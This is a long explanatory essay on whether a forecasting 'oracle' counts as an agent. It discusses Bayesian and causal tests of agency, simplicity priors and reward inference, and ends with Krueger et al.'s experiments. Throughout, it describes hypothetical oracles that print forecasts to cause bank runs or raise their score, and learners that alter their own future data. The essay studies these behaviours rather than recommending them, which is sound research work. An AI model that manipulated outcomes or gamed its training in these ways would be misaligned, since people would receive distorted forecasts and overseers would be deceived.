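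The same work notes that simplicity depends on the language of description, and that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. Here the tables describe the oracle's output as "higher" or "lower". If they described it as "further from 0.5" or "nearer to 0.5", the device would need only one row. The oracle printed the answer further from 0.5 eleven times out of twelve, so the one-row device would get the same likelihood as the agent, 1/156, and the odds would be even.

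The verdict therefore depends on which features the device is allowed to use, as it did in the mazes. A table that included the direction of the shortest route to the magenta balloon would have predicted the straight path to it much better.

Choosing the features is partly a claim about the oracle's mechanism. To use a row for "the more predictable answer is higher", the oracle must have some information about both answers and how far each is from 0.5. A search that starts from the baseline and stops at the first accurate forecast never finds the other answer, so it can't compare the two. An observer who knows that the oracle works like this can leave out the two-row table as unrealistic, but without that knowledge, leaving it out gives the agent hypothesis an unfair advantage.

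An uncertain observer can average over the possible tables, just as over the possible goals. Giving equal weight to the original baseline rule and the five tables above yields a probability of about 1/1,218 and odds of 7.8 to 1 for the agent. If the observer also averages over all four goals, the odds fall to 2 to 1.

Asking more questions can separate the agent from the two-row table, but the result may favour either one. Suppose the newspaper asks 120 questions, 60 of each kind, and the oracle prints the more predictable answer 110 times. If the ten exceptions are split evenly between the two kinds, the evidence favours the agent by about 8 to 1. If all ten occur when the more predictable answer is the lower number, as in the rail strike question, it favours the table by about 50 to 1. An oracle that errs only towards high numbers is not just pursuing predictability carelessly, and the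 table captures this because each row has its own error rate.

### Which questions count?

Suppose the newspaper asks 100 questions on which the more predictable answer is always on the baseline's side, and the oracle prints that answer every time. Both hypotheses match all 100 answers, and the record has a probability of 1/101 under each, so the odds are still even. After a thousand such questions, both probabilities would be 1/1,001. If the oracle printed the other answer to one of these questions, that would count equally against both hypotheses.

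The calculation is simplest if the observer knows how often the oracle makes errors. Suppose the error rate is one in ten. An answer that only the agent hypothesis predicts then has a probability of 0.9 under that hypothesis and 0.1 under the device hypothesis, so it multiplies the odds in favor of the agent hypothesis by 9. An answer that only the device hypothesis predicts divides those odds by 9. When both hypotheses predict the same answer to a question, the odds stay the same whatever the oracle answers.

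When the error rate is unknown, agreed questions still can't favour one hypothesis by themselves, but they can change how much the disputed questions favour either one. The agent hypothesis matches six of the seven disputed answers, and the device hypothesis matches one. The formula gives both records the same probability, 1/8 × 1/7 = 1/56, so the odds from these seven questions alone are even.

This happens because the formula allows error rates close to 1. The seven answers fit an oracle that usually prefers predictable outcomes and an oracle that usually avoids the baseline's side equally well. The five agreed questions count against the second, because the oracle chose the baseline's side on all five. Adding them raises the odds from 1:1 to 77:1, even though both hypotheses predicted them equally well.

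An observer can avoid most of this oddity by ruling out error rates above one half, on the grounds that a system that usually does the opposite of what a hypothesis predicts doesn't fit that hypothesis. The seven disputed questions then favour the agent hypothesis by 27 to 1, and all twelve favour it by 154 to 1.

It therefore makes sense to choose questions on which the hypotheses disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, used this idea to compare neural networks as models of human vision. Networks that read handwritten digits well mostly agree about ordinary digits, so ordinary digits are little help in determining which network reads them as people do. The researchers therefore generated images that one network classified as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. They showed 30 people 720 of these images, along with 100 ordinary digits.

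People's answers can't match both networks on such an image, so they must count against at least one. Sometimes they counted against both, because people saw no digit at all. An oracle could surprise an observer in the same way by printing neither attracting forecast, and one that maximised its score without restricting itself to accurate forecasts usually would.

Golan and colleagues say that experimenters should ideally choose images by how much each response is expected to reduce their uncertainty about which model is right. This was too hard to calculate for their networks, so they used a simpler measure of disagreement. The calculation is easy for the oracle. With even odds and a known error rate of one in ten, a disputed question removes on average 0.53 of the one bit of uncertainty, while an agreed question removes none.

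The newspaper could find disputed questions by looking for events whose baseline is on the same side as the less predictable answer. If all twelve questions were disputed and the oracle still printed the more predictable answer eleven times, the odds would be 584 to 1 for the agent, provided the observer had ruled out error rates above one half. With the original formula, the odds would be even again.

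### Too few possible answers

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object in *Discovering Agents* (2022) to using this kind of test on systems that can do very little. They interpret Orseau and colleagues' test as counting a system as an agent if a goal gives a shorter description of its behaviour. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour already has a very short description, and no goal can make it much shorter.

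A single question to the oracle is such a case. Recording which of two answers it printed takes one bit, so no hypothesis can save more than that. Under the formula used here, every hypothesis gives the first answer a probability of 1/2, which saves nothing. If the newspaper had asked only about the rail strike, the odds would have stayed at one to one whatever the oracle printed.

Pooling many questions helps, because an oracle can answer twelve two-way questions in 4,096 different ways, so listing its answers takes 12 bits. If its answers have a probability of 1/156 given its goal, an observer who knows the goal can describe them in about 7.3 bits, a saving of 4.7. But the observer also has to specify the goal. Picking it from four possible goals takes two bits, which reduces the saving to 2.7. Picking it from 32 takes five bits, which makes the description longer than a list of the answers.

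The observer has to specify the goal only once, however many questions the newspaper asks. With 110 matches out of 120, the goal saves about 66 bits, enough to offset a much longer description of what the oracle prefers.

This answers only part of Kenton and colleagues' objection. With more questions, a goal can shorten the description, but so can a rule. If all ten exceptions are of the rail-strike kind, the two-row table saves about 72 bits, more than the goal does. Pooling also assumes that the oracle chooses the same way every time. If the developers retrain it halfway through, or if it treats questions about banks differently from questions about strikes, the observer is combining answers produced by different selection rules. And if the newspaper then asks about something far more important, such as whether a war will break out, the oracle's single answer will still reveal almost nothing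 about its preferences on that subject. The observer can only rely on the earlier answers and hope that the oracle chooses between war and peace as it chose between a strike and no strike.

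## Does a mechanical description always compete with the goal-based one?

So far the observer has picked a few goals and a few rules by hand, and the verdict has depended on that choice. One remedy is to have the device hypothesis cover every rule that a computer program could follow, and the agent hypothesis cover every goal that a program could score.

The observer can't give equal weight to infinitely many hypotheses. The usual solution is a simplicity prior, which halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. A rule that takes 20 bits to write starts with about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 30. Orseau and colleagues consider this the ideal prior for devices if one ignores the computation it requires. If some program of ℓ bits describes the system correctly, the device mixture never does more than ℓ bits worse than that program,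 however long the record becomes.

### A device that contains an agent

One of those programs is an interpreter, which reads the description of a goal, works out which actions are best, and does what an agent with that goal would do. Let c be the interpreter's length in bits and ℓ_u the length of a goal u. Together they make a device of c + ℓ_u bits that gives every output the same probability as an agent pursuing u. The device mixture includes all such devices, so

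M_D(y | x) ≥ Σ 2^(−c − ℓ_u) × π_u(y | x) = 2^(−c) × M_G(y | x).

Dividing gives M_G / M_D ≤ 2^c, so an observer who starts with even odds can never reach odds above 2^c to 1 in favour of the agent.

Suppose a newspaper words every question differently, and the oracle always prints whichever of two accurate answers keeps depositors calm. A lookup table needs a new row for each wording and uses one bit per answer. The goal-based description might need 10 bits for the goal and another 200 for the interpreter. Learning the error rate over n questions adds log₂(n + 1) bits.

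| Questions | Lookup table | Goal | Interpreter running the goal | Agent's lead over the better device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | 13.5 bits | 213.5 bits | −3.5 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 16.7 bits | 216.7 bits | 83 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 20.0 bits | 220.0 bits | 200 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 23.3 bits | 223.3 bits | 200 bits |

The agent's lead grows while its only rival is the table. Once the interpreter becomes the better device, the lead stops at 200 bits.

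A lead of 200 bits is still enormous, about 10^60 to 1. The strongest result for an agent in the maze experiments, 700 trillion to 1, is only 49 bits, which is enough to store about six letters of text. A program that finds routes through a maze would almost certainly need more than that, even without counting a map, so the ceiling would probably not have changed that verdict.

The ceiling is low when planning is easy. To act on a preference for predictable outcomes, an interpreter only has to compare how far two numbers are from 0.5. That takes very few bits, which is why a one-row table brought the odds back to even in the worked example. The ceiling also depends on the programming language, since c would be tiny in a language with a built-in planning command.

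The interpreter may not be a real rival to the goal-based description, because writing it out means stating the goal and then adding instructions for pursuing it. If the best device turns out to be "the interpreter, applied to calm banks", the observer has learned that the oracle behaves as though it wants calm banks, even if the test classifies the oracle as a device.

### Goals that fit anything

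The same trick works in the other direction. For any deterministic device, we can define a goal that scores 1 whenever the system does what the device would do and 0 otherwise. An agent with this goal behaves exactly like the device, and the goal is only a few bits longer than the device's program. The device description's lead is therefore also limited to those few bits, plus the bits needed to learn the agent's error rate, which total about ten after a thousand answers.

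The sympathetic critic who thought that devices capture the design stance also worried about such goals, and called them spurious. In a maze, a spurious goal might reward exactly the squares the triangle happened to cross. For an oracle, it might be to print 10%, then 90%, then 10% again, and so on to the end of the record.

A simplicity prior effectively penalises a goal that merely lists the behaviour. In the worked example, specifying twelve two-way answers takes 12 bits, and learning the error rate divides the probability by a further 13. The list therefore contributes at most 1/4,096 × 1/13, or about 1/53,000, compared with 1/4,096 for tossing a coin.

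The critic also worried that a trivial goal, such as one that gives the same reward whatever happens, would best predict every behaviour, because every behaviour is optimal for it. That would be a serious flaw in a test based only on whether behaviour was optimal. But in the formula of Orseau and colleagues, an agent is equally likely to choose any of several equally good actions. A trivial goal makes all actions equally good, so it predicts behaviour no better than random guessing.

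A spurious goal is a bigger problem when it copies a short rule. "It wants to print the lowest accurate number" makes the same predictions as "it prints the lowest accurate number" and is only slightly longer, so the prior hardly penalizes it. The maze experiments avoided this problem because the researchers chose four sensible goals themselves, and the critic objected that the method offers no way to search for goals without choosing them by hand.

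### Can every behaviour be the best behaviour for something?

McGregor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a prior. They assume the observer already knows how the system would behave after every possible sequence of inputs, so further observation couldn't help. They then ask which combinations of beliefs and goals would make that behaviour optimal, where success means bringing about the goal event at least once.

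Every system has at least one goal-based description, because an observer can always say that the system believes success is impossible. If the system believes that nothing it does will make a difference, then every action is as good as any other. This attribution is trivial and explains nothing, because it would fit any other behaviour equally well.

Their earlier result about behaviour without randomness also holds under a stricter standard, which requires the behaviour to be the only optimal one for some beliefs and goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give the full proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* and also show that no random behaviour meets this standard.

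One half of the proof constructs an imaginary environment for any given behaviour without randomness. The system has a 3/4 chance of success at each step, up to and including the step where it first departs from that behaviour. After that step, success is impossible. A system that never departs is certain to succeed eventually. One that first departs at the third step has only three chances to succeed, so it fails with probability (1/4)³, or 1/64.

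The other half concerns randomness. Suppose an oracle tosses a fair coin to choose between two accurate forecasts, 10% and 90%. Its chance of reaching any given goal is the average of the chances it would have by printing each number. If printing 10% gives it an 80% chance of reaching the goal and printing 90% gives it a 60% chance, tossing the coin gives it a 70% chance, so it would do better to print 10%. If the two chances are equal, tossing the coin works as well as printing either number, so the toss can be consistent with pursuing a goal, but no goal requires it.

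An observer could still say that this oracle wants to be accurate and likes predictable worlds, which would explain why it never prints 60%. But the same goal would fit an oracle that always kept depositors calm and one that always caused a panic. These three oracles differ only in how they break the tie, and only a mechanical description covers that.

The Bayesian test is more lenient because it assumes that agents break ties evenly, so a fair coin counts neither for nor against the preference for predictable worlds. If the coin is biased, the assumption fails. Suppose the oracle prints 10% on 80 questions out of 100 and 90% on the rest. A device with a single row learns this proportion and beats the even split by about 23 million to 1. The observer could keep the agent description by saying that the oracle wants calm but makes a mistake one time in five. By the formula for two options,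 this predicts the record exactly as well as the device does, so adding the goal doesn't improve the prediction.

In one kind of case, a goal does require randomness. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to turn at the second of many identical exits but can't remember whether any have gone by. Any fixed rule makes the driver turn at the first exit or never. Turning at each exit with probability ½ gives a ¼ chance of success, which is the best a driver without memory can do.

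An oracle could be in the same position. Suppose it forgets each question after answering it, and wants one of two identical banks to get a calm forecast and the other an alarming one. It would always fail if it gave both banks the same forecast, but would succeed half the time if it chose each forecast by flipping a fair coin. The limit on memory makes this random behaviour uniquely optimal, so a goal could explain it. To use that explanation, an observer would need independent evidence that the oracle doesn't remember its earlier answers.

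McGregor and colleagues show that requiring a system's supposed beliefs to change sensibly as it learns excludes very few silly attributions. If a behaviour is optimal for some beliefs and goal, it stays optimal for the beliefs that result from updating by Bayes' rule at each step, provided that each update also assumes that success hasn't happened yet. This assumption is reasonable for a system that only needs to succeed once, because its actions no longer matter after it has succeeded. If the system has limited memory, as in the driver's case, such a sequence of beliefs may not exist.

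### Charging for computing time

These arguments treat all programs of the same length as equally good, however long they take to run. The interpreter may be short and still take longer than the age of the universe to choose a move.

A speed prior lowers a program's weight according to its running time as well as its length. One measure of this kind, which comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, so that each doubling of the time costs as much as one extra bit. Suppose an interpreter plans a route by trying every sequence of 36 moves in four directions. That is 4^36 sequences, and the time costs 72 bits. Planning 72 moves ahead in this way costs 144 bits. (A better program would work backwards from the goal and take far fewer steps.)

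The penalty for the interpreter is therefore no longer fixed. It grows with the difficulty of getting from the goal to the right action, and the agent's lead can grow with it. Orseau and colleagues introduce the speed prior for this reason, and also because a computer can calculate it, unlike the pure simplicity prior.

But the speed prior penalizes only devices for computation time. The observer works out the agent's best actions, and the time this takes doesn't count against the agent hypothesis. Any slow device can then avoid the penalty if it is redescribed as a goal. Orseau and colleagues worry that everything might end up looking like an agent, and suggest penalizing goals more heavily to compensate. For example, a goal of ℓ bits could start with a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ), which counts its length twice.

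The sympathetic critic couldn't find a case where this fails, but complained that the penalty is arbitrary. There is no argument for counting the length twice rather than three times or one and a half times. The penalty also applies to sensible goals, so it might favour devices for the wrong reasons.

Under Levin's measure, the penalty on goals can be too weak to exclude a spurious one. Suppose a 30-bit program runs for 2^80 steps. Described as a device, it has a complexity of 110 bits. Described by the goal "to do what this program does", it might have a complexity of 35 bits, which the penalty doubles to 70. The spurious goal would still beat the device description by 40 bits, or about a trillion to one. The same penalty would add 50 bits to a sensible goal that takes 50 bits to state, which can be enough to make that goal very unlikely.

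A more principled fix would be to penalize agents for planning time as well. But an agent would then incur the same time penalty as the interpreter running its goal, and its advantage would again be limited to c bits. The advantage can exceed that limit only if the observer can get from the goal to the action with less computation than a program built from scratch. Dennett's chess player can do this, since a person who already knows how to find good moves needs only to be told that the computer wants to win. Orseau and colleagues mention that a prior could depend on the observer's own computing limits and background knowledge, but they don't develop one.

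### A thermostat or a Go player?

Orseau and colleagues informally compare the two kinds of description for three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path, which Newton's laws give directly. For a thermostat, "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally short, so length favors neither description. For a game-playing computer such as AlphaGo, length favors the goal-based description, because the goal is far shorter than the list of the network's weights.

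The Go example depends on how one charges for time. A short program could state the rules of Go and search every continuation for a winning move. It would be a device, and much shorter than the list of weights. But Go has about 10^170 legal positions. Levin's logarithm turns that many steps into only about 565 bits, so the search program would still be far cheaper than the weights. If the observer instead adds the number of steps directly to the length, which is a harsher measure, the search program is hopeless. (It would also predict perfect play, which the network doesn't always achieve.)

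An oracle has parts of both kinds. Its ability to forecast resembles AlphaGo, because a mechanical description of its huge forecasting network would be far longer than "it gives accurate answers". The selection rule only chooses among a handful of accurate forecasts. Its goal-based description, "it prefers predictable outcomes", and its mechanical one, "it prints the accurate number furthest from 0.5", are as close in length as the two descriptions of the thermostat. The mechanical description "it starts from the baseline and corrects itself" is also short, and doesn't translate naturally into a goal.

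A preference for calm banks could be of either kind. If every question asks for the probability of a bank run, the preference amounts to printing the lowest accurate number. If the questions are about interest rates, a merger and a minister's resignation, no simple feature of the number shows which answer will keep depositors calm. A device would have to predict how readers will react to each answer, which looks more like choosing a move in Go.

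However, the oracle must already predict readers' reactions to be accurate. If its selection rule can use those predictions, the device needs only one more instruction, to print the accurate forecast that leads to the fewest withdrawals. That instruction is again about as short as the goal. The goal-based description has a large advantage only over devices that can't use these predictions. Whether to include a device that can use them depends partly on how the oracle works, which may not be clear from its answers alone.

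### Good at wanting calm, or bad at wanting panic?

The observer has also assumed that an agent tries to reach its goal and mostly succeeds. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone.

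Take an oracle that prints 10% whenever 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate forecasts of a bank run. All of these pairs fit:

| What it wants | How it chooses among the accurate forecasts |
|---|---|
| Calm banks | Picks the best one for its goal |
| Bank runs | Picks the worst one for its goal |
| Nothing | Prints 10% whatever it wants |
| To print 10% | Picks the best one for its goal |
| Not to print 10% | Picks the worst one for its goal |

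Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't reliably favour the first pair. Any correct pair generates the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The last three pairs can each be written as the shortest program for the behaviour plus a few instructions, so they are always close to the simplest possible, even for very complicated systems. The second pair is the first with a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner, so it is about as long as the first.

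Penalising computing time doesn't help either. An oracle with no goal that follows a fixed rule takes no longer to run than the rule does. The greedy pairs can also avoid the extra time of checking each possible answer against the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann show that their planner could recognise when a goal merely amounts to "do what this program does", and run the program once. Limiting the length of only the goal or only the planner also fails, because each of the last three pairs has one part that is almost empty.

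The five pairs give the same answer to every question as long as the oracle keeps choosing in the same way, so the differences between them don't matter for predicting it. They matter if that changes, for example if the developers improve the oracle's planning while leaving its goal alone. An oracle that wanted calm banks would go on printing 10%, but one that had wanted runs and had been choosing badly would start printing 90%. The differences also matter to anyone who wants to satisfy a system's preferences, a problem Armstrong and Mindermann consider for human beings. They show that whatever a would-be helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

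The Bayesian test avoids most of this ambiguity by fixing the planner in advance. In the worked example, the observer removed the rest by ruling out error rates above one half. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as roughly rational. The observer could not have inferred it from any amount of behaviour.

One critic replied that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and degenerate pairs exist there too, such as an empty initial universe and a law that lists everything that happens afterwards. The critic also pointed out that a degenerate pair has to contain a program for the behaviour. If the shortest such program works by pursuing the real goal with the real planner, the real pair is at least as simple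 as any degenerate one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this is not so for people, because human biases are intricate, people disagree about which choices are irrational, and nobody has found a simple method for separating biases from wants. The critic answered that these reasons show that the real pair is complicated, but not that something simpler generates the same behaviour. A defender of the conjecture can reply that the real pair also specifies which choices are mistakes. The behaviour doesn't contain this information, and there is a great deal of it, so it must make the pair longer unless it can be derived easily.

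An oracle is a more favourable case than a human being because it may have no elaborate biases, and a plain goal with a competent planner could well be the shortest program for what it does. But the critic's reply doesn't rule out the pair in which both the planner and the goal are negated. A strict simplicity prior would favour the plain pair only by the few bits it takes to write the two minus signs, which is weak evidence about whether an oracle wants calm or panic. Knowing how the oracle was trained is more useful. Developers who rewarded good forecasts have a reason to expect competence at forecasting, though not at anything they never rewarded.

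Another reply is to examine the agent's algorithm. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She might want his money and think she will win, or want to flatter him and think she will lose. She calls in both cases, but we could distinguish them by their algorithms. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half.

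This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and a trained network has no such labels. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* shows that the interpreter of a system's internal states can have so much freedom that even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as influencing the world. A consistent interpretation may therefore be one of many, and the observer needs some reason beyond consistency to prefer it.

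### When the goal-based account wins

One proposed measure of goal-directedness takes the length of the shortest program that would serve a goal at least as well as the system does, and subtracts the length of the goal and the beliefs that go with it. A trivial goal scores nothing, because the shortest possible program serves it perfectly. A spurious goal scores about zero, because the program it copies is no longer than the goal. The thermostat's goal of keeping the room near a set temperature also scores about zero. Winning at Go can score highly, but only if the measure of complexity accounts for computing limits. If it counted length alone, every score would again stay below c because of the interpreter.

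For an oracle, this means that the goal has to be short. A preference with separate exceptions for rail strikes, elections and cold weekends starts to become a list of answers. Deriving the answer from the goal also has to require a long or slow program, while the observer has some other, easier way to do it. For example, an experienced editor can often guess which of two forecasts would sell more newspapers without simulating any readers, but a device that didn't already model readers would need many rules to make the same guess.

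The questions also have to vary, because a preference that is hard to imitate in general may be easy to imitate on the questions people actually ask. Suppose an oracle has chosen the forecast that sells the most newspapers in answers about banks, football transfers, hurricanes and divorces. If the profitable answer was sometimes the highest accurate number, sometimes the lowest and sometimes one in between, "it wants to sell newspapers" replaces a separate rule for each subject. If the newspaper had asked only about bank runs, the same oracle might have answered 90% every time, and an observer could have predicted its answers perfectly without thinking about sales.

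## Would changing the oracle's situation reveal more than watching its answers?

An observer who suspects that an oracle prints 90% to sell newspapers can change what sells instead of waiting for questions about hurricanes and divorces. Suppose the newspaper starts giving away free copies whenever it forecasts a likely bank run. Alarming forecasts now lose sales, so an oracle that wanted sales should begin printing 10%. An oracle that always prints the highest accurate number would keep printing 90%.

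Kenton and colleagues use tests like this to define agency. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy (the rule that turns its information into actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

### A mouse, some cheese and a rock

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of slipping to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30.

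Now the experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, and going left succeeds with probability 0.70. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left after enough trials to learn about the change. It should also switch if the cheese keeps its original odds but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. A mouse that turns right out of habit would keep turning right in both cases.

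The same kind of experiment can show which things the mouse wants for their own sake. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting the cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues contrast the mouse with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. No object could stop the water better, but the rock does so only by accident. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and the water would flow past. They argue that the Bayesian test might wrongly classify such a rock as an agent, because the test considers only what a system actually does. This criticism may be unfair for the rock, since "it stays where it is" is a very short device description, but it is reasonable for an oracle that has only ever faced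 one kind of situation.

### Four situations for an oracle

Suppose readers react to forecasts of a bank run according to the curve

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.05)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.8).

The accurate forecasts are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8, and the outcome at 0.05 is the most predictable. Repeated correction moves away from 0.5, so an oracle that starts at the baseline of 0.6 and corrects itself will end at 0.8.

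An experimenter could change this situation in three ways, one at a time:

- Readers come to distrust reassuring forecasts. The lowest accurate forecast rises from 0.05 to 0.35 (which replaces 0.05 in the formula), so 0.8 is now the most predictable. The baseline stays at 0.6, because it is the chance of a run when the newspaper prints nothing.
- The developers add one point to the oracle's quadratic score whenever a run happens, whatever it forecast. The scoring rule is still strictly proper, because a forecaster with no influence gets the same expected bonus for every report. But this oracle can earn the bonus by causing a run. An accurate forecast of 0.05 now scores 0.955, and an accurate forecast of 0.8 scores 1.48.
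- The baseline falls to 0.3, while readers react to forecasts as they did at first.

The table shows what six oracles would print if they knew about each change.

| How the oracle chooses | At first | Distrustful readers | Bonus for runs | Lower baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, any forecast | 0 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Highest score among accurate forecasts | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
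| Accurate, then prefers predictable outcomes | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accurate, then prefers calm | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accurate, then prefers runs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Corrects itself from the baseline | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

Someone who saw only the first situation couldn't tell the three oracles that print 0.05 apart, or the two that print 0.8. The three changes distinguish all six. Making the readers distrustful identifies the oracle that prefers calm. The bonus shows whether an oracle values predictable outcomes for their own sake or only because they score well, much as the mouse's reaction to the ice shows why it cares about its position. Lowering the baseline distinguishes the oracle that prefers runs from the one that only corrects its mistakes.

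A long record of ordinary forecasts might contain the same evidence, but only if readers' reactions and the baseline happened to vary independently. An experimenter can change one while holding the other fixed.

These changes to the oracle's situation still can't distinguish "it prefers predictable outcomes" from "it prints the accurate number furthest from 0.5", but we don't need to distinguish them to apply the causal definition. A system that follows the rule about numbers changes its forecast when the forecast's effects change, so it is an agent by that definition, however simple the rule is.

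The definition also counts the correcting oracle as an agent, one that pursues accuracy. That oracle ignored readers' new distrust only because it never tried the low forecasts the distrust affected. If the highest accurate forecast had moved from 0.8 to 0.85, it would have printed 0.85, so it too adapts to its own influence. Classifying an oracle as an agent in this sense gives little information about which fixed point it will choose, much less than the pattern of changes it responds to.

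Reading that pattern correctly depends on what the experimenter records. Kenton and colleagues note that their method labels something a goal only relative to the variables in the model. If the model leaves out the real goal, the method will instead label the variables that directly affect that goal as goals. Suppose an experimenter records forecasts and bank runs but doesn't know about scores. When the developers introduce the bonus, an oracle that wants points will switch from 0.05 to 0.8, and the experimenter may think it has come to want bank runs.

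### Where does the oracle end?

The table covers the case where the oracle knows about each change, but a trained network may have no way of finding out. Kenton and colleagues discuss the same problem for a thermostat. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold. By their definition, the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as one. Similarly, a system trained by reinforcement learning usually stops adapting once training ends, so the training process is an agent but the finished system generally isn't.

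Suppose a frozen oracle has learned to print 0.05 for a certain kind of bank, and nobody tells it that readers have become distrustful. It will keep printing 0.05, although the real chance of a run is now about 20%. If its developers resume training on the new outcomes and hold those outcomes fixed during training, the forecast will rise to the nearest accurate number, 0.35.

The forecast moved from 0.05 to 0.35 because training started from the old answer and stopped at the first point where the errors averaged out. If the developers had started again from the baseline of 0.6, the forecast would have ended at 0.8. An oracle that prefers calm would also move from 0.05 to 0.35, so an observer who compared the old and new forecasts might conclude that this oracle has that preference. A tester who retrains an oracle therefore has to control where the training starts.

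Researchers who study forecasts that affect outcomes usually consider the whole cycle of training and deployment. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes how developers repeatedly optimise a model whose deployment then changes the data. In this picture, the cycle can adapt even if each model in it is frozen. Some frozen models can also adapt by themselves. For example, a language model may change its forecast without retraining if its prompt mentions that readers have become distrustful.

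The boundary also matters inside the oracle. One design described earlier has a part that estimates the score of every possible forecast and another that prints the forecast with the highest estimate. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar system, in which a "critic" estimates the reward for each action and an "actor" chooses actions using those estimates. The critic aims only to estimate rewards correctly, so an analyst who treats it as the only agent will conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake, because the two parts together steer the world towards higher rewards. By the same reasoning, an oracle could steer a bank towards a run even though no part of the oracle aims at that by itself.

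Developers may try to remove the influence by grading the system against a model of people instead of what people do. Everitt and colleagues proposed this for a recommender system, which would earn points for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would gain it nothing. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on where the user model comes from. If the developers fit it to data on past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect users will change the model, the score and therefore the recommendations, so the system would still adapt to its influence on users. An oracle graded against simulated depositors could have the same problem if the developers keep updating the simulation with real depositors' reactions.

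Where to draw the boundary of the system depends on what one wants to predict. Someone predicting the headline the oracle will print tomorrow should test the frozen oracle, including anything it reads before answering, but should test the training process to predict what next year's oracle will print. Kenton and colleagues think people looking for goal-directed behaviour often need to include the process that created the system, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

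### Telling an oracle about other oracles

One AI safety researcher has proposed changing the information a model has about other models like it. A model that tries to be helpful and a model that predicts what a helpful AI would write may give the same answers. But if someone tells both models what most helpful AIs do, the predictor should change its answers more, because this is direct information about what it predicts.

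Anyone can try a simple version of this test by filling a model's prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. An agent that wants to behave well should still do so, whatever it did before, while a predictor should infer that it is predicting a badly behaved AI and continue behaving badly.

The researcher cautioned that the agent should also shift somewhat, because what other helpful AIs do is evidence about what is helpful. The test is therefore better for ranking several models than for deciding whether a particular one is a predictor. The researcher also cautioned that there will be no effect to measure unless the model believes what the tester tells it.

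A tester could tell a newspaper's oracle that most oracles print the lower accurate forecast when asked about banks like this one. If the oracle chooses by working out what an oracle would print, its forecast should move from 0.8 to 0.05. If it prefers bank runs, its forecast should stay at 0.8. The first caveat applies here too, because an oracle that only wants to be accurate might revise its forecast if it treats other oracles' forecasts as evidence about how readers react.

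### Learners that made their own data easier

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examined whether learning systems exploit their influence. They built two very small tests in which a learner could improve its results either by doing its task well or by changing the data it would face later.

In the prediction test, the learner had to predict two random numbers, each centred on zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other lost all its randomness on the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 added about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current round but reduced later errors. A learner that did this failed the test.

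The other test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner played each round against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round but lowered the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperated would average 0, and one that always defected would average −0.5. The developers had instructed the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it passed the test if it defected.

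Ordinary learning methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed. The grading had not changed, but selection favoured learners that happened to have made their own future easier.

The failure can also occur without selection over long periods. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the dilemma test in three of five runs without any population, and kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the last round too, so its rewards tend to be higher when it cooperates. Q-learning's value estimates wrongly attributed those higher rewards to the current move.

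Krueger and colleagues then changed the learners' situation by moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefited from its investment. This reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary learning, although cooperation sometimes stayed as high as 20% when the population was small and selection happened every round. By the causal definition, this is evidence of agency in the training process, because it produced different behaviour when the behaviour had different effects.

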